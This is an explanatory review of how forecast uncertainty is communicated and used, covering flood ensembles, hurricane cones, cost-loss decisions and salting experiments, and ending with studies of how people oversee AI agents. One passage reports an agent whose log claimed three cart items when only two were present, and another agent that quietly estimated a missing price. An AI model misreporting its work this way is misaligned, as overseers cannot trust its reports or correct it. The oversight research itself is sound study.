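Flood forecasters usually have to decide from a range of river levels whether to issue a warning. Thielen, Ramos and colleagues (2005), in *1st workshop on the use of ensemble prediction system in flood forecasting*, watched 11 forecasters from eight European countries do this with data from three real situations that summer. Working in groups of two or three, they received new forecasts for three successive days and decided each time whether to alert the emergency authorities. In each case, one group did not receive the ensemble-based flood forecasts.

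The forecasters valued the ensemble when it agreed with the single forecasts, because the agreement made them more confident. When it contradicted the single forecasts, most found it more confusing than helpful, and one called it "noise". But they found it valuable when two single forecasts contradicted each other, and groups that had to work without it missed it.

Dismissing a conflicting forecast as noise can discard useful evidence. Suppose floods happen in half of the situations a forecaster faces, and two forecasts are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 out of 68). When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. A forecaster who dismisses the second forecast will remain 80% confident in the first when the evidence supports only 50%.

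Agreement is also weaker evidence if the forecasts' errors are not independent. If the second forecast always copies the first, their agreement leaves the chance of being right at 80%. If it copies half the time and is independent otherwise, agreement raises the chance to about 86%. In the European exercise, one of the single forecasts and the 51-member ensemble both came from ECMWF, so we would expect some agreement between them. The other single forecast came from the German weather service, so its agreement with the ensemble was probably better evidence.

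The chart's layout may have added to the confusion. Most participants found 51 river-level curves on one graph hard to interpret. Ten of the 11 participants preferred rows of boxes showing when each forecast crossed an alert level. They also said they understood the ensemble better as they worked through more cases.

When the ensemble showed large uncertainty more than three days ahead, the groups tended to wait for the next forecast, which can be sensible if enough time remains to act. But once they had issued a high alert, they tended to keep it even if the risk fell, until they were sure the danger had passed. So the same change in the forecast could have a different effect depending on what they had already told the authorities.

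Demeritt, Cloke and colleagues (2007) concluded from similar group exercises that flood forecasters may understand risk and uncertainty differently from the people promoting ensembles. *Challenges in communicating and using ensembles in operational flood forecasting* (Demeritt, Nobert and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with forecasters across Europe, who had varied and sometimes contradictory ideas about how skilful ensembles were. Attitudes to false alarms and blame also affected how people used ensembles.

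A larger study suggests that caution about ensembles was common in practice. *The European Flood Alert System and the communication, perception, and use of ensemble predictions* (Demeritt, Nobert and colleagues, 2013) draws on visits to 25 forecasting centres and interviews with 69 forecasters, officials and policymakers in 17 countries. Flood forecasters generally welcomed the ensemble-based alerts as a "pre-alert" that prompted them to watch more closely, but in most cases the alerts alone did not lead to earlier warnings or further preparations. Doubts about the ensemble can't fully explain this, since the researchers also point to obstacles within the institutions.

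### Expecting a cone to show spread

Eastern Research Group surveyed industry decision-makers, nearly half of whom called themselves experts. Some of them read the hurricane cone's width as the uncertainty of the current forecast and also thought the cone showed where strong winds could occur or when they would arrive. The survey report gives no percentages for these errors, so its results can't be compared directly with those of the survey of Floridians.

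The respondents rated the cone as more important to their decisions than spaghetti plots, which show disagreement among current forecasts. They may therefore be looking for spread in the cone, which doesn't show it. The odds of agreeing that the cone gave them everything they needed to decide on preparations were about two and a half times as high for respondents in energy and utilities as for those in other sectors. Respondents whose organisations had suffered badly in a hurricane were less likely to agree.

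The study also included interviews with 12 meteorologists from the weather services of Bermuda, Canada, Cuba, Jamaica, Mexico and the Netherlands. They saw the cone's fixed width as a limitation. All were enthusiastic about a cone whose width would vary with confidence in the forecast, and they suggested using ensembles to trim it.

Such a cone would match what many users already believe, but it would need a reliable spread. If the models shared a mistake about the winds steering a storm, their agreement would narrow the cone even though the forecast was wrong. The fixed cone at least includes the effects of mistakes the models shared in the past five years, because its width is based on what storms did.

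### Spread from an AI weather model

Weather services now face the same question with AI ensembles. When all the members share one learned algorithm, as ECMWF's do, any error it has learned will affect them all. Tiny errors also grow slowly in AI models, and members that drift apart too slowly will agree too closely unless the designers add variation in some other way.

Forecasters may also find this spread harder to interpret. The forecasters Demuth's team observed called some processed probabilities a "black box" and trusted them less because they couldn't see what had gone into them or assess the errors. Managers in the 2007 survey wanted access to individual members so they could see why the forecasts diverged, for example by comparing members that began with a deeper or shallower area of low pressure. With an AI ensemble, a forecaster can still compare the members' weather maps but can't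 trace a difference to a particular formula for clouds or convection. Both studies concerned earlier kinds of guidance, so they are only indirect evidence about how forecasters judge AI ensembles.

A forecaster can check spread without understanding where it comes from, because comparing it with error or drawing a rank histogram requires only past forecasts and their outcomes. The choice of past cases matters more for an AI model, because it learns from historical weather and testing it on the same years would make it look better than it is. An older version's record may also be a poor guide to the retrained model.

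Combining an AI ensemble with a physics-based one could reduce shared mistakes. NOAA's combined ensemble does better than either half, probably in part because the two halves make somewhat different errors. But AI models usually learn from reconstructions of past weather that physics-based models helped produce, so the two halves' errors may not be fully independent.

### Asking for the record

For *Forecaster priorities for improving probabilistic flood forecasts* (2013), Wetterhall, Pappenberger and colleagues asked European flood forecasters what would improve their system. Participants at a 2012 workshop voted with ten-kronor coins. Using several models received the most money, and reporting past performance came third. In a later questionnaire, reporting past performance came first and using several models of how rivers respond to rain came second. The differences at the top were small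 and individual priorities varied, but both improvements would help forecasters judge how much to trust agreement among forecasts.

An overseer could ask for the same things, although this is an inference from weather forecasting. Suppose an AI system simulates the hospital's database transfer 20 times, and the transfer takes less than four hours in every run. The overseer could ask how long earlier transfers took when their simulations agreed as closely. If 30 of 40 such transfers took less than four hours, the agreement supports a chance of about 75% that this one will too, not near certainty.

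A second simulator might then make the same prediction. To judge how much that should raise the estimate, the overseer would need the second simulator's forecasts for the same 40 transfers. If it had also predicted less than four hours for all 40, it would have been wrong about the same ten, and its agreement would be no reason to go above 75%.

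## Whether uncertainty information improves decisions and trust

An overseer who puts the chance of a quick transfer at 75% still has to decide whether to approve it, just as a road manager who hears of a 20% chance of ice has to decide whether to salt the roads. The right choice depends on both the probability and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protecting against an event costs C and prevents a loss of L if the event happens. Someone who never protects loses L only when the event happens, so if its probability is p, their average loss is p × L. Protecting is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than p × L. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule, which is to protect when p is greater than C/L, the cost-loss ratio.

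For example, suppose a fruit grower can heat an orchard overnight for $2,000, and a frost would do $20,000 of damage if the orchard were unheated. The cost-loss ratio is 2,000/20,000, or 10%. Over 100 nights with a 15% chance of frost, heating every night would cost $200,000, while about 15 frosts would do about $300,000 of damage to an unheated orchard. Over 100 nights with a 5% chance, heating would cost the same, but about five frosts would do about $100,000 of damage. The grower should heat when the chance of frost is 15% but not when it is 5%, even though frost is unlikely in both cases.

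The rule assumes the grower knows both amounts and can express them in the same units, which is difficult when the loss is a life. L is only the damage that protection prevents, so if the heaters saved only half the crop, the threshold would rise to 20%. The forecasts must also be calibrated. The rule minimises average cost over many decisions, but a grower who would be bankrupted by one bad frost could sensibly heat at 5%. It also assumes a single choice between acting and not acting, with no option to wait for a better forecast. Steele (2018), a scientist at the Met Office, the UK's weather service, told offshore operators that real decisions are often more complex but that the rule is still a sensible basis for handling probabilities.

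People with different costs should act at different probabilities. A 20% chance of frost justifies action for this grower, but not for a neighbour whose cost-loss ratio is 40%. A forecaster who announces only "frost" or "no frost" in effect chooses one threshold for both.

### The flood at Grand Forks

In early 1997 the US National Weather Service forecast that the Red River would crest at 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The city prepared for a flood two or three feet higher. In April the river reached about 54 feet, flooded much of the city and forced most of its roughly 50,000 residents to leave.

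The forecast had no margin of error. In the 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, Nate Silver estimated from earlier flood forecasts that the margin was about nine feet either way. If 90% of errors fell within that margin and followed a bell curve, the river had about a 29% chance of exceeding 52 feet and a 36% chance of exceeding 51. A crest of 54 feet or more had about a one-in-six chance, so the forecast was not unusually bad. By the cost-loss rule, a 29% chance of flooding justified any precaution that cost less than 29% of the damage it would prevent.

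Some people had taken 49 feet as the highest the river could go. According to Silver, the forecasters had left out the uncertainty because they feared the public would lose confidence in the forecast. Nobody can know whether a stated range would have led the city to build higher or move people sooner, and the city might not have had time to do enough. But residents who were given a single number had no reason to think their defences had roughly a one in three chance of failing.

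### Experiments with icy roads

To test whether uncertainty information improves decisions, researchers can give people the same choices with different forecasts and pay them according to the results. *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information* (Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment of this kind with 51 students at Pennsylvania State University. The students acted as managers of a road-salting company. Salting cost 1,000 tokens a night, and the penalty for leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night ranged from 2,000 tokens on Saturday to 10,000 on Wednesday. Salting was therefore worthwhile above a 50% chance of freezing on Saturday but above only a 10% chance on Wednesday, so no single rule about temperature would work for the whole week.

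All the students saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. One group knew only that the average error was about 2°F. A second group also saw the likely size of that night's error, and a third saw both this and the probability of freezing.

| Information | Average expected profit per month (tokens) | Average actual profit per month (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 14,180 | 14,530 |
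| Temperature and that night's likely error | 15,590 | 14,530 |
| Temperature, likely error and chance of freezing | 15,840 | 14,690 |

Students given uncertainty information took less risk and had a higher expected profit, which is what their choices would earn on average if the same nights happened many times. Showing the probability of freezing as well as the likely error made no clear difference. The groups' actual profits were almost identical, because luck over three simulated months hid the benefit of better decisions. Someone judging the forecasts by actual profits would have concluded that uncertainty information was useless.

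Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc used a similar task in a 2012 study, which LeClerc (2014) describes in detail in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. Salting cost $1,000 in play money and the penalty was always $6,000, so students should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. One group saw only a temperature. Two groups also saw the chance of freezing, one as a percentage and the other as a number of "days like this" out of 100. A fourth group saw the temperature and advice from a computer program, which recommended salting when the chance of freezing was 17% or higher but did not show the probability.

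| Forecast | Average shortfall per night compared with the best decisions | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $205 | 2.82 |

Students who saw either form of probability made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than those who saw only a temperature. Following the advice would have been optimal, but the group that received it did not do clearly better than the group that didn't.

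These figures come only from the 150 students who saw a set of fairly accurate forecasts before a set with errors twice as large. Among the 134 who saw the less accurate forecasts first, the type of forecast made no significant difference. LeClerc also left out half the months because many students had run out of money by the end. The benefit of probabilities is therefore less certain than the table suggests.

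Showing probabilities also made one kind of mistake more common. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the percentage failed to salt on 65% of nights, compared with 51% for those who saw only a temperature. A 20% chance apparently seemed too small to act on. Students who saw percentages and reported a threshold said they salted at about 31% on average, far above 17%. Of the 155 students who saw either form of probability, only two described anything like dividing the cost by the penalty.

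The percentage group still did better overall because mistakes close to the threshold cost little. At a 20% chance of freezing, the expected penalty is $1,200, so failing to salt wastes only $200 on average. At 10%, needless salting wastes $400, and this group did much less of that. But if the threshold is 1% and the loss is a disaster, people who wait until a risk feels large enough could make a far more harmful mistake.

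### Beyond the laboratory

Students in a laboratory may be better with numbers than most people. In *The Met Office Weather Game*, Stephens, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2019) tested a larger and more varied group with an online game. More than 8,000 players helped an ice-cream seller choose where and when to work. Each player saw one of seven temperature displays and one of nine rainfall displays, some of which showed uncertainty. Players had to decide, for example, which of two towns was more likely to reach 20°C, and then say how sure they were that it would.

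Information about uncertainty greatly improved the players' decisions. It also did not confuse them when it added nothing useful, although forecasters often worry that it will. However, the players had chosen to take part, and the game used made-up places so that their own attitudes to risk would not affect their answers. The game therefore showed that people could use the information, but not what they would do with their own money or safety at stake.

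Reviews of the wider research support this conclusion. In a 2022 systematic review, Ripberger and colleagues concluded that people can use probabilities to make better decisions if forecasters present them carefully. According to the Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* (2026), a review of 25 years of research argues that public understanding should not be a barrier to probability forecasts. These conclusions are compatible with the evidence that many people misunderstand what a 30% chance of rain refers to, because in most of the decision experiments the researchers defined the event precisely and told participants the consequences of each mistake. A person reading a forecast at home has to work out both.

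### Counting dots

A quantile dotplot makes a threshold easier to apply by showing a probability as a small number of dots. Kay, Kola and colleagues developed it in 2016 for predictions of when a bus would arrive. The designer divides the range of possible arrival times into equally likely parts and places one dot in each. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance. If three dots lie before 8.10, a passenger who reaches the stop at 8.10 has about a 15% chance of missing the bus. Someone willing to accept a 10% chance can count two dots from the left and arrive by the time the second dot marks.

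People's probability estimates varied somewhat less with these dots than with a smooth curve. In 2018 Fernandes, Walls and colleagues tested decisions by paying people to choose when to leave for a bus. Those who saw 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible expected payoff, about five percentage points more than people who saw no uncertainty. This suggests the display helps people who would never calculate a cost-loss ratio, although the control group already did fairly well.

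The dots are not a random sample of outcomes, so they avoid the accidental gaps that spaghetti plots can have. But the display can't show very rare events. With 20 dots, the earliest is usually placed so that the bus has only a 2.5% chance of arriving before it, and an outcome with a 1% probability gets no dot. This hardly matters to a passenger, who can take the next bus.

### A note of low confidence

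Forecasters sometimes have doubts that a probability doesn't capture, because a model might leave out something important or a region might have few instruments. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) tested the effect of adding a note about the forecasters' confidence to a forecast. Participants played a power company's operator in an area with high wildfire risk. They looked at a chart of predicted wind speed and chose whether to turn off a circuit in case the wind went above 50 mph.

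A correct choice earned 5 cents. Turning the circuit off always cost 2 cents, and leaving it on when the wind crossed 50 mph cost 10 cents. If the probability of crossing is p, the average earnings in cents are:

- turning it off: 5p − 2
- leaving it on: 5(1 − p) − 10p, which equals 5 − 15p

The two are equal when 20p = 7, so the break-even probability is 35%. Someone who turns the circuit off needlessly ends up 7 cents worse off than if they had left it on, and someone who leaves it on wrongly ends up 13 cents worse off than if they had turned it off, which gives the same 35% as 7/(7 + 13). Dividing the 2-cent cost by the 10-cent penalty would wrongly give 20%, because it ignores the 5-cent reward, which also depends on the choice.

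In the first experiment, 296 people saw charts with a note of low confidence, a note of high confidence or no note. The low-confidence note raised the odds of a shut-off by about 84% when the chance of high wind was 25%, but lowered them by about 26% when the chance was 50% and by about 42% when it was 75%. The note seems to have made people less sure how to act on the chart, not simply more cautious, because caution would have raised shut-offs at every level. High-confidence notes had little effect, except at a 95% chance of high wind, where they made shut-offs more likely.

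By the experiment's payments, all three changes were for the worse:

| Chance of high wind | Better choice | Average loss from making the other choice | Effect of the low-confidence note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Leave on | 2 cents | More shut-offs |
| 50% | Turn off | 3 cents | Fewer shut-offs |
| 75% | Turn off | 8 cents | Fewer shut-offs |

The participants may have had good reason to respond as they did. The researchers made the outcomes match the percentages on the charts, but outside an experiment, a forecaster's doubts may mean that the percentage is wrong. If a forecaster doubts a 25% estimate and the true chance could be 40%, shutting off the power is reasonable. The note didn't indicate which way the forecast might be wrong or by how much, and Fygenson and colleagues deliberately left open how far confidence should change a decision. People had to guess, and those told that the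 forecaster doubted a 75% forecast moved towards the more dangerous choice.

Two further experiments, with 314 and 312 people, used a medium-confidence note in place of the no-note condition and compared words with icons and with effects drawn on the forecast. The pattern held, though less consistently. Colour and blurred icons worked much like words. Transparent icons and a dark "fog" around the forecast made the difference between low and high confidence larger when the risk was below the break-even point and smaller when it was above. Medium confidence did not reliably differ from high, so a three-level scale may give users little more than a two-level one.

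The participants were members of the public who could earn a bonus of less than a dollar. Fygenson and colleagues report that in earlier work on a similar task, experienced grid operators responded to different displays much as other people did, but accepted much less risk overall.

That earlier work also found that people shut off the power more readily when shown a 95% band than a 50% band. One explanation is that they act when the band touches the danger line. The top of the band touches that line when the chance of exceeding it is 25% for a 50% band, but only 2.5% for a 95% band. A designer who chooses the band's width may therefore also be choosing the risk at which viewers act, probably without realising it. Fygenson and colleagues used 50% bands, which happen to make acting when the band touches the line profitable when the break-even point is 35%.

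### False alarms

People may stop listening to warnings if the danger repeatedly fails to appear. But when the cost-loss ratio is low, a good warning system has to give many false alarms. If people should act at a 20% chance and the forecast is exactly 20%, four out of five warnings will be false alarms.

One possible remedy is to warn less often. LeClerc and Joslyn tested this in a 2015 study, using the salting task with a $5,000 penalty, which made a 20% chance of freezing the best threshold for salting. A control group saw only the temperature. The other students also saw advice from a program that recommended salting at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of freezing, and about half of them saw the probability of freezing as well. The analysis covered 354 students, who each made decisions for the same 60 nights. It froze on 18 of those nights.

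| Program recommends salting at | False alarms | Missed freezes | Cost of following all the advice | Trust, advice only (1 to 6) | Trust, advice and probability (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 0 | $56,000 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | $55,000 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | $60,000 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | $70,000 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Trust generally rose as false alarms became rarer, and decisions were worst when the program recommended salting almost every night. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not clearly improve decisions, trust or compliance. Keeping the threshold at 20% and also showing students the probability worked better. They followed the advice more often, and the expected cost of their decisions fell from about $1,050 to $991 a night.

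People gave the highest trust rating to the program whose advice would have cost the most to follow. It rarely gave a false alarm, but it missed 11 of 18 freezes. Trust is therefore a poor goal in itself, because a forecaster can raise it by withholding warnings that people need.

This experiment tested only high false-alarm rates: 68% of warnings were false at the 10% threshold, and 53% were still false at the 40% threshold. People might have trusted a system much more if its warnings were nearly always right. Evidence from real storms is somewhat reassuring. LeClerc cites research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily from a hurricane said or showed that they would evacuate again.

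Lost trust can be hard to recover. In the 2012 study, students who began with accurate forecasts gave them an average trust rating of 2.86 out of 5. Those who saw the same forecasts after a run of poor ones rated them at 2.36 and made worse decisions with them. Showing probabilities may reduce the loss of trust, because a freezing night looks like a plain mistake after a forecast of "34°F" but not after "34°F, with a 30% chance of freezing". When the errors doubled, students who saw probabilities salted the roads more often on nights when salting was right, while students who didn't see them salted less often.

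### Forecasts that change

Forecasters may predict 2 inches of snow for Wednesday on Monday, then 10 inches on Tuesday. Newer forecasts are usually more accurate, but forecasters sometimes hesitate to make a large change because they think it will confuse people. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) tested whether this concern is justified in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*. In the study, 398 students saw one forecast from Monday and another from Tuesday, then advised schools whether to close on Wednesday. They lost 2 points if they advised closing, and 6 points if they advised staying open and at least 6 inches fell, so closing was the better choice when the chance of that much snow was above 33%.

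Inaccuracy reduced trust, as expected. Each inch of error in Tuesday's snowfall forecast raised the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15%. But each inch of change between the two forecasts lowered those odds by about 7%, so students trusted changing forecasts slightly more. The researchers suggest that a change alerted students to the uncertainty and made them more careful.

Their earlier study, published in 2020, had found instead that changing a forecast reduced trust, though less than inaccuracy did. That study used small, tightly controlled changes of about 2 inches, whereas the later one used forecasts based on a real snowstorm, with changes of up to 8 inches. This difference might explain the conflicting results, but nobody has shown that it does. Both studies suggest that keeping an outdated forecast for the sake of consistency is a mistake, because inaccuracy harms trust more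 than changing the forecast does.

Students who also saw the probability of at least 6 inches trusted the forecasts more (3.99 out of 6, compared with 3.82), and inaccuracy harmed their trust slightly less. They also made better decisions, but only by about 0.06 points per decision. Over all 130 decisions, that would come to about 8 points, or 24 cents at the experiment's exchange rate.

These students judged a series of separate storms, and a changed forecast could lose them only points. An emergency manager who has already paid for trucks and overtime may be much less forgiving when a forecast changes.

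### Trust in displays of several forecasts

Showing several forecasts reveals their disagreement but seems to reduce people's trust. Fygenson and colleagues cite a 2022 study of COVID-19 forecasts by Padilla and others, in which people trusted summary displays more than charts that showed several forecasts at once. *Striking a Balance* similarly reports that the chart with eight selected lines was best for predicting the outcome, but that displays that combined the forecasts more fully may be best for gaining trust.

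This may be a reason for a public health agency to publish a summary if it needs people to accept its forecast. But if the forecasts disagree, lower trust could be the correct response. We can't tell from these ratings whether a person noticed a real weakness in the forecasts or just found the chart untidy. A better test would vary the accuracy of the forecasts and check whether people's trust changed with it.

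### Probabilities, impacts and advice

Many officials want help making decisions more than they want probabilities. In 2013 Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers told a meeting of atmospheric scientists, "We need less data and more decision-level information." Walsh explained that 61 models of a storm's track were not helpful. Weather services have responded partly with impact-based warnings, which describe how hard the wind will blow and also what the weather may do, such as block roads or cut off power.

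Some experimental evidence supports this approach. In a New Zealand survey that Potter and colleagues published in 2018, people who read about a storm's likely impacts were more concerned and understood better what could happen than people who read only about the weather. But they were hardly more likely to say they would protect themselves. Descriptions of impacts help people estimate their loss, which is one part of the cost-loss rule, but a vivid description of a flood does not show whether its probability is 2% or 60%.

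The salting experiments give some support for showing probabilities, since advice alone barely helped. Students followed the program for an average of only three nights before abandoning it. This was understandable, since 25 of its 42 recommendations to salt in the more accurate set of forecasts were false alarms. In a second experiment with 169 students, LeClerc gave some of those who got advice a mathematical explanation of how the program worked and others a description of the long-term benefit of following it, but neither made a difference. People may also suspect that general advice ignores their own circumstances, which is a reason some give for staying behind in hurricanes.

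The same experiments also contain evidence in favor of advice, because students given percentages did worse than those given advice when the risk was low but still worth acting on. A recommendation can correct the feeling that 20% is negligible. LeClerc therefore ran a third experiment, in which students who saw both advice and a probability made better decisions than those who saw only a temperature. Their expected costs were between $1,034 and $1,054 a night, compared with $1,121, mostly because they salted less often when it wasn't needed. They still failed to salt on more than half of the low-risk nights when they should have, about as often as the students who saw only a temperature.

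It is less clear whether advice from officials would do as badly as advice from a computer program in a game. LeClerc cites field research in which official warnings persuaded people to evacuate, although about 40% of Gulf Coast residents ignored mandatory orders before Hurricane Ike in 2008. An evacuation order also comes with other cues, such as closed shops, police at the door and neighbours packing their cars, that the game's salting advice lacks.

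When forecasters issue advice or warnings, they make a judgement that the public would otherwise have to make. The Met Office uses a matrix that combines how likely an event is with how severe its impact would be. Roberts (2025) describes the decision as hard to formalise and hard to make consistently, because forecasters must weigh many factors that they can't easily put into numbers. A yellow warning can mean either that minor disruption is likely or that severe disruption is possible but unlikely, and someone deciding whether to cancel a school trip would need to know which.

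### Advice from the system that made the plan

Of these cases, the program in the salting experiments most resembles an AI system that recommends its own plan, although the students were making decisions about roads rather than supervising an AI. By analogy, an overseer would need to see the recommendation, the probability and the losses on which it depends.

Suppose the hospital can make an extra copy of its patient records before the database transfer. The copy would cost $6,000 in staff time and prevent a $300,000 loss if the transfer destroyed the originals, so the cost-loss ratio is 2%. If the AI system predicts a 4% chance that the transfer will destroy the originals, the hospital should make the copy, because the expected loss without it is $12,000. An overseer who saw only "4%" might dismiss the risk, just as the students dismissed 20%.

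The system might also advise against the copy because it had valued the records at $100,000, which would put the threshold at 6%. That advice would be wrong for this hospital even if the 4% forecast were perfectly calibrated. The overseer could correct the advice only if the system displayed the $100,000 valuation.

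## What overseers of AI agents are shown, and how well they use it

An AI agent takes a goal from a user, plans how to reach it and carries out the plan with software such as a web browser. People who supervise agents typically see a list of the plan's steps, requests for permission before some actions and a record of what the agent did. They usually don't see the probabilities of the plan's possible outcomes or how those outcomes were valued in choosing the plan.

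### Plans, permissions and logs

Microsoft's Magentic-UI, a research interface for an agent that browses websites, runs code and handles files, has all three features. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes how people use it. The user types a task, such as buying museum tickets, and the agent lists the steps it intends to take. The user can edit this plan, for example to require the museum's own website instead of a reseller's. While the agent works, the user can watch its browser or take over. The agent has to ask before taking an action it can't reverse, such as a payment. It also writes a line of text about each action, with links to screenshots, and finishes with an answer and a summary.

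OpenAI described similar controls when it announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025. It promised that "ChatGPT requests permission before taking actions of consequence" and that users could interrupt it at any time (quoted in Passi and Singh, 2026, *The Oversight Fallacy*).

Neither description mentions predicted consequences, with or without probabilities. A plan might include the step "buy two tickets for Friday" without giving the chance that the museum is closed on Friday or that the tickets can't be refunded. A user who gets a permission request learns that the action matters, but still has to work out what could go wrong and how likely it is. Other products may offer more than these two.

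Some builders let users choose which actions, such as deleting files, need permission. Because this sorts actions by type rather than risk, deleting a duplicate photo and deleting the only copy of a patient's records would produce the same request. A user who sees many harmless requests has little reason to read the next one closely.

### Errors that people missed

Grunde-McLaughlin's team ran three studies of how well people find an agent's mistakes, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. The tasks were to add a particular pizza to a shopping cart, save a website's tuna appetizers to an alphabetised file, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

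The person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipes task in 5 of 10 and the aquarium task in 10 of 12, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although residency affects the price.

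The pizza error shows that someone who checks an agent's work by reading the agent's own account can miss any error the account repeats. One participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

Participants also found the full record long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or checked the details only when something seemed wrong. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

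### A clearer display and misplaced confidence

The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" version explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions. Participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct, or could say they had too little information.

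| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per task (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 |

Each summary was paired with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible list of steps is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly. This is also a concern for plan approval, where a list of steps may be all the overseer has.

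For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full log and linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the original display and four with the new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could check answers on the web.

Accuracy was 72.9% with the original display and 77.1% with the new interface, a difference of only two judgements out of 48. The published averages also make it possible to work out where those two judgements came from:

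| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that participants accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error (seconds) | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new interface didn't help people catch more errors. It may have helped them catch errors faster, but the study was so small that the 95% confidence interval for the time difference includes zero.

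The confidence ratings are more worrying. People who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one when they used the original display, but about equally sure when they used the new interface, so their doubts no longer indicated which answers to recheck. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be part of the cause. They added the ticks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a tick. Viewers of the hurricane cone similarly rated their own understanding highly but answered few questions correctly.

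The confidence result rests on 11 wrongly accepted answers with each display, and its interval barely excludes no effect. All the participants worked in technology and had used agents. Many redid the task themselves on the web, which may have hidden a difference between the displays, and several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. They were also checking finished work, whereas an overseer who must approve a plan has to judge what might happen.

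### Predicted outcomes for unmanned vehicles

Military researchers have tested displays for people who oversee AI agents. They use "transparency" to mean the amount of information an agent gives about itself, and many of them use a three-level model that Chen and colleagues published in 2014. The first level covers the agent's goals and proposed actions, the second covers its reasoning, and the third covers the plan's predicted consequences, its chances of success and the uncertainty of those predictions.

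In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative. Plan B was better in three of every eight missions, because the agent had not taken new intelligence or orders into account. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. One showed only the plans, another added the agent's reasoning, and the third also marked what was uncertain, for example by making a vehicle's icon partly transparent and adding the sentence "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

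*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the results for the two fuller displays and how much they improved on the plans alone. The last column below combines decisions on good and bad recommendations in the experiment's ratio of five to three.

| Display | Accepted a good recommendation | Rejected a bad recommendation | Right decisions overall |
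|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Showing people the uncertainty barely changed how often they accepted good plans, but it cut the share of bad plans they accepted from 33% to 19%. Workload and response time did not rise. People also trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display, which included uncertainty, than with the plans alone.

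This is the most encouraging result for showing overseers an agent's uncertainty, but accounts of it differ. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019) write in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* that the uncertainty information had a minimal effect on performance beyond the effect of the reasoning. That fits the two-point rise in acceptance of good plans, but not the 14-point rise in rejection of bad ones. The information supporting the agent's recommendations was also always accurate, which an overseer of a real agent can't count on.

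A second experiment used a clearer layout. Bars compared the two plans on speed, fuel, sensor coverage and vehicle capability, and a hollow circle marked an uncertain prediction. A sentence explained the uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how long the search will take", followed by the assumption the agent had made. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) report in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* that people performed better with the fuller displays and that their trust better matched the agent's reliability. Workload didn't rise significantly, but people took longer to respond.

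It isn't clear from the published accounts how much of this improvement came from showing uncertainty. According to Cha and colleagues, the first display showed reasoning, the second added projected outcomes, and the third added uncertainty, and performance improved with the third. In the 2020 paper, the displays were instead a basic one, one with reasoning, and one with reasoning and uncertainty. An earlier paper, *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, warned that showing uncertainty could make people trust the agent less and find it harder to use.

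Experiments that added predicted outcomes separately have had mixed results. Bhaskara describes a study by Selkowitz and colleagues in which people monitored a robot travelling with a squad of soldiers. Showing how much fuel and other resources the robot expected to use helped them understand its reasoning and what would happen next. When the display also showed uncertainty, they no longer scored clearly better than with the simpler displays. In a route-planning study by Wright and colleagues, people who saw how each choice would affect their resources used more fuel than people who saw only the agent's reasoning, so the prediction seems to have made their decisions worse.

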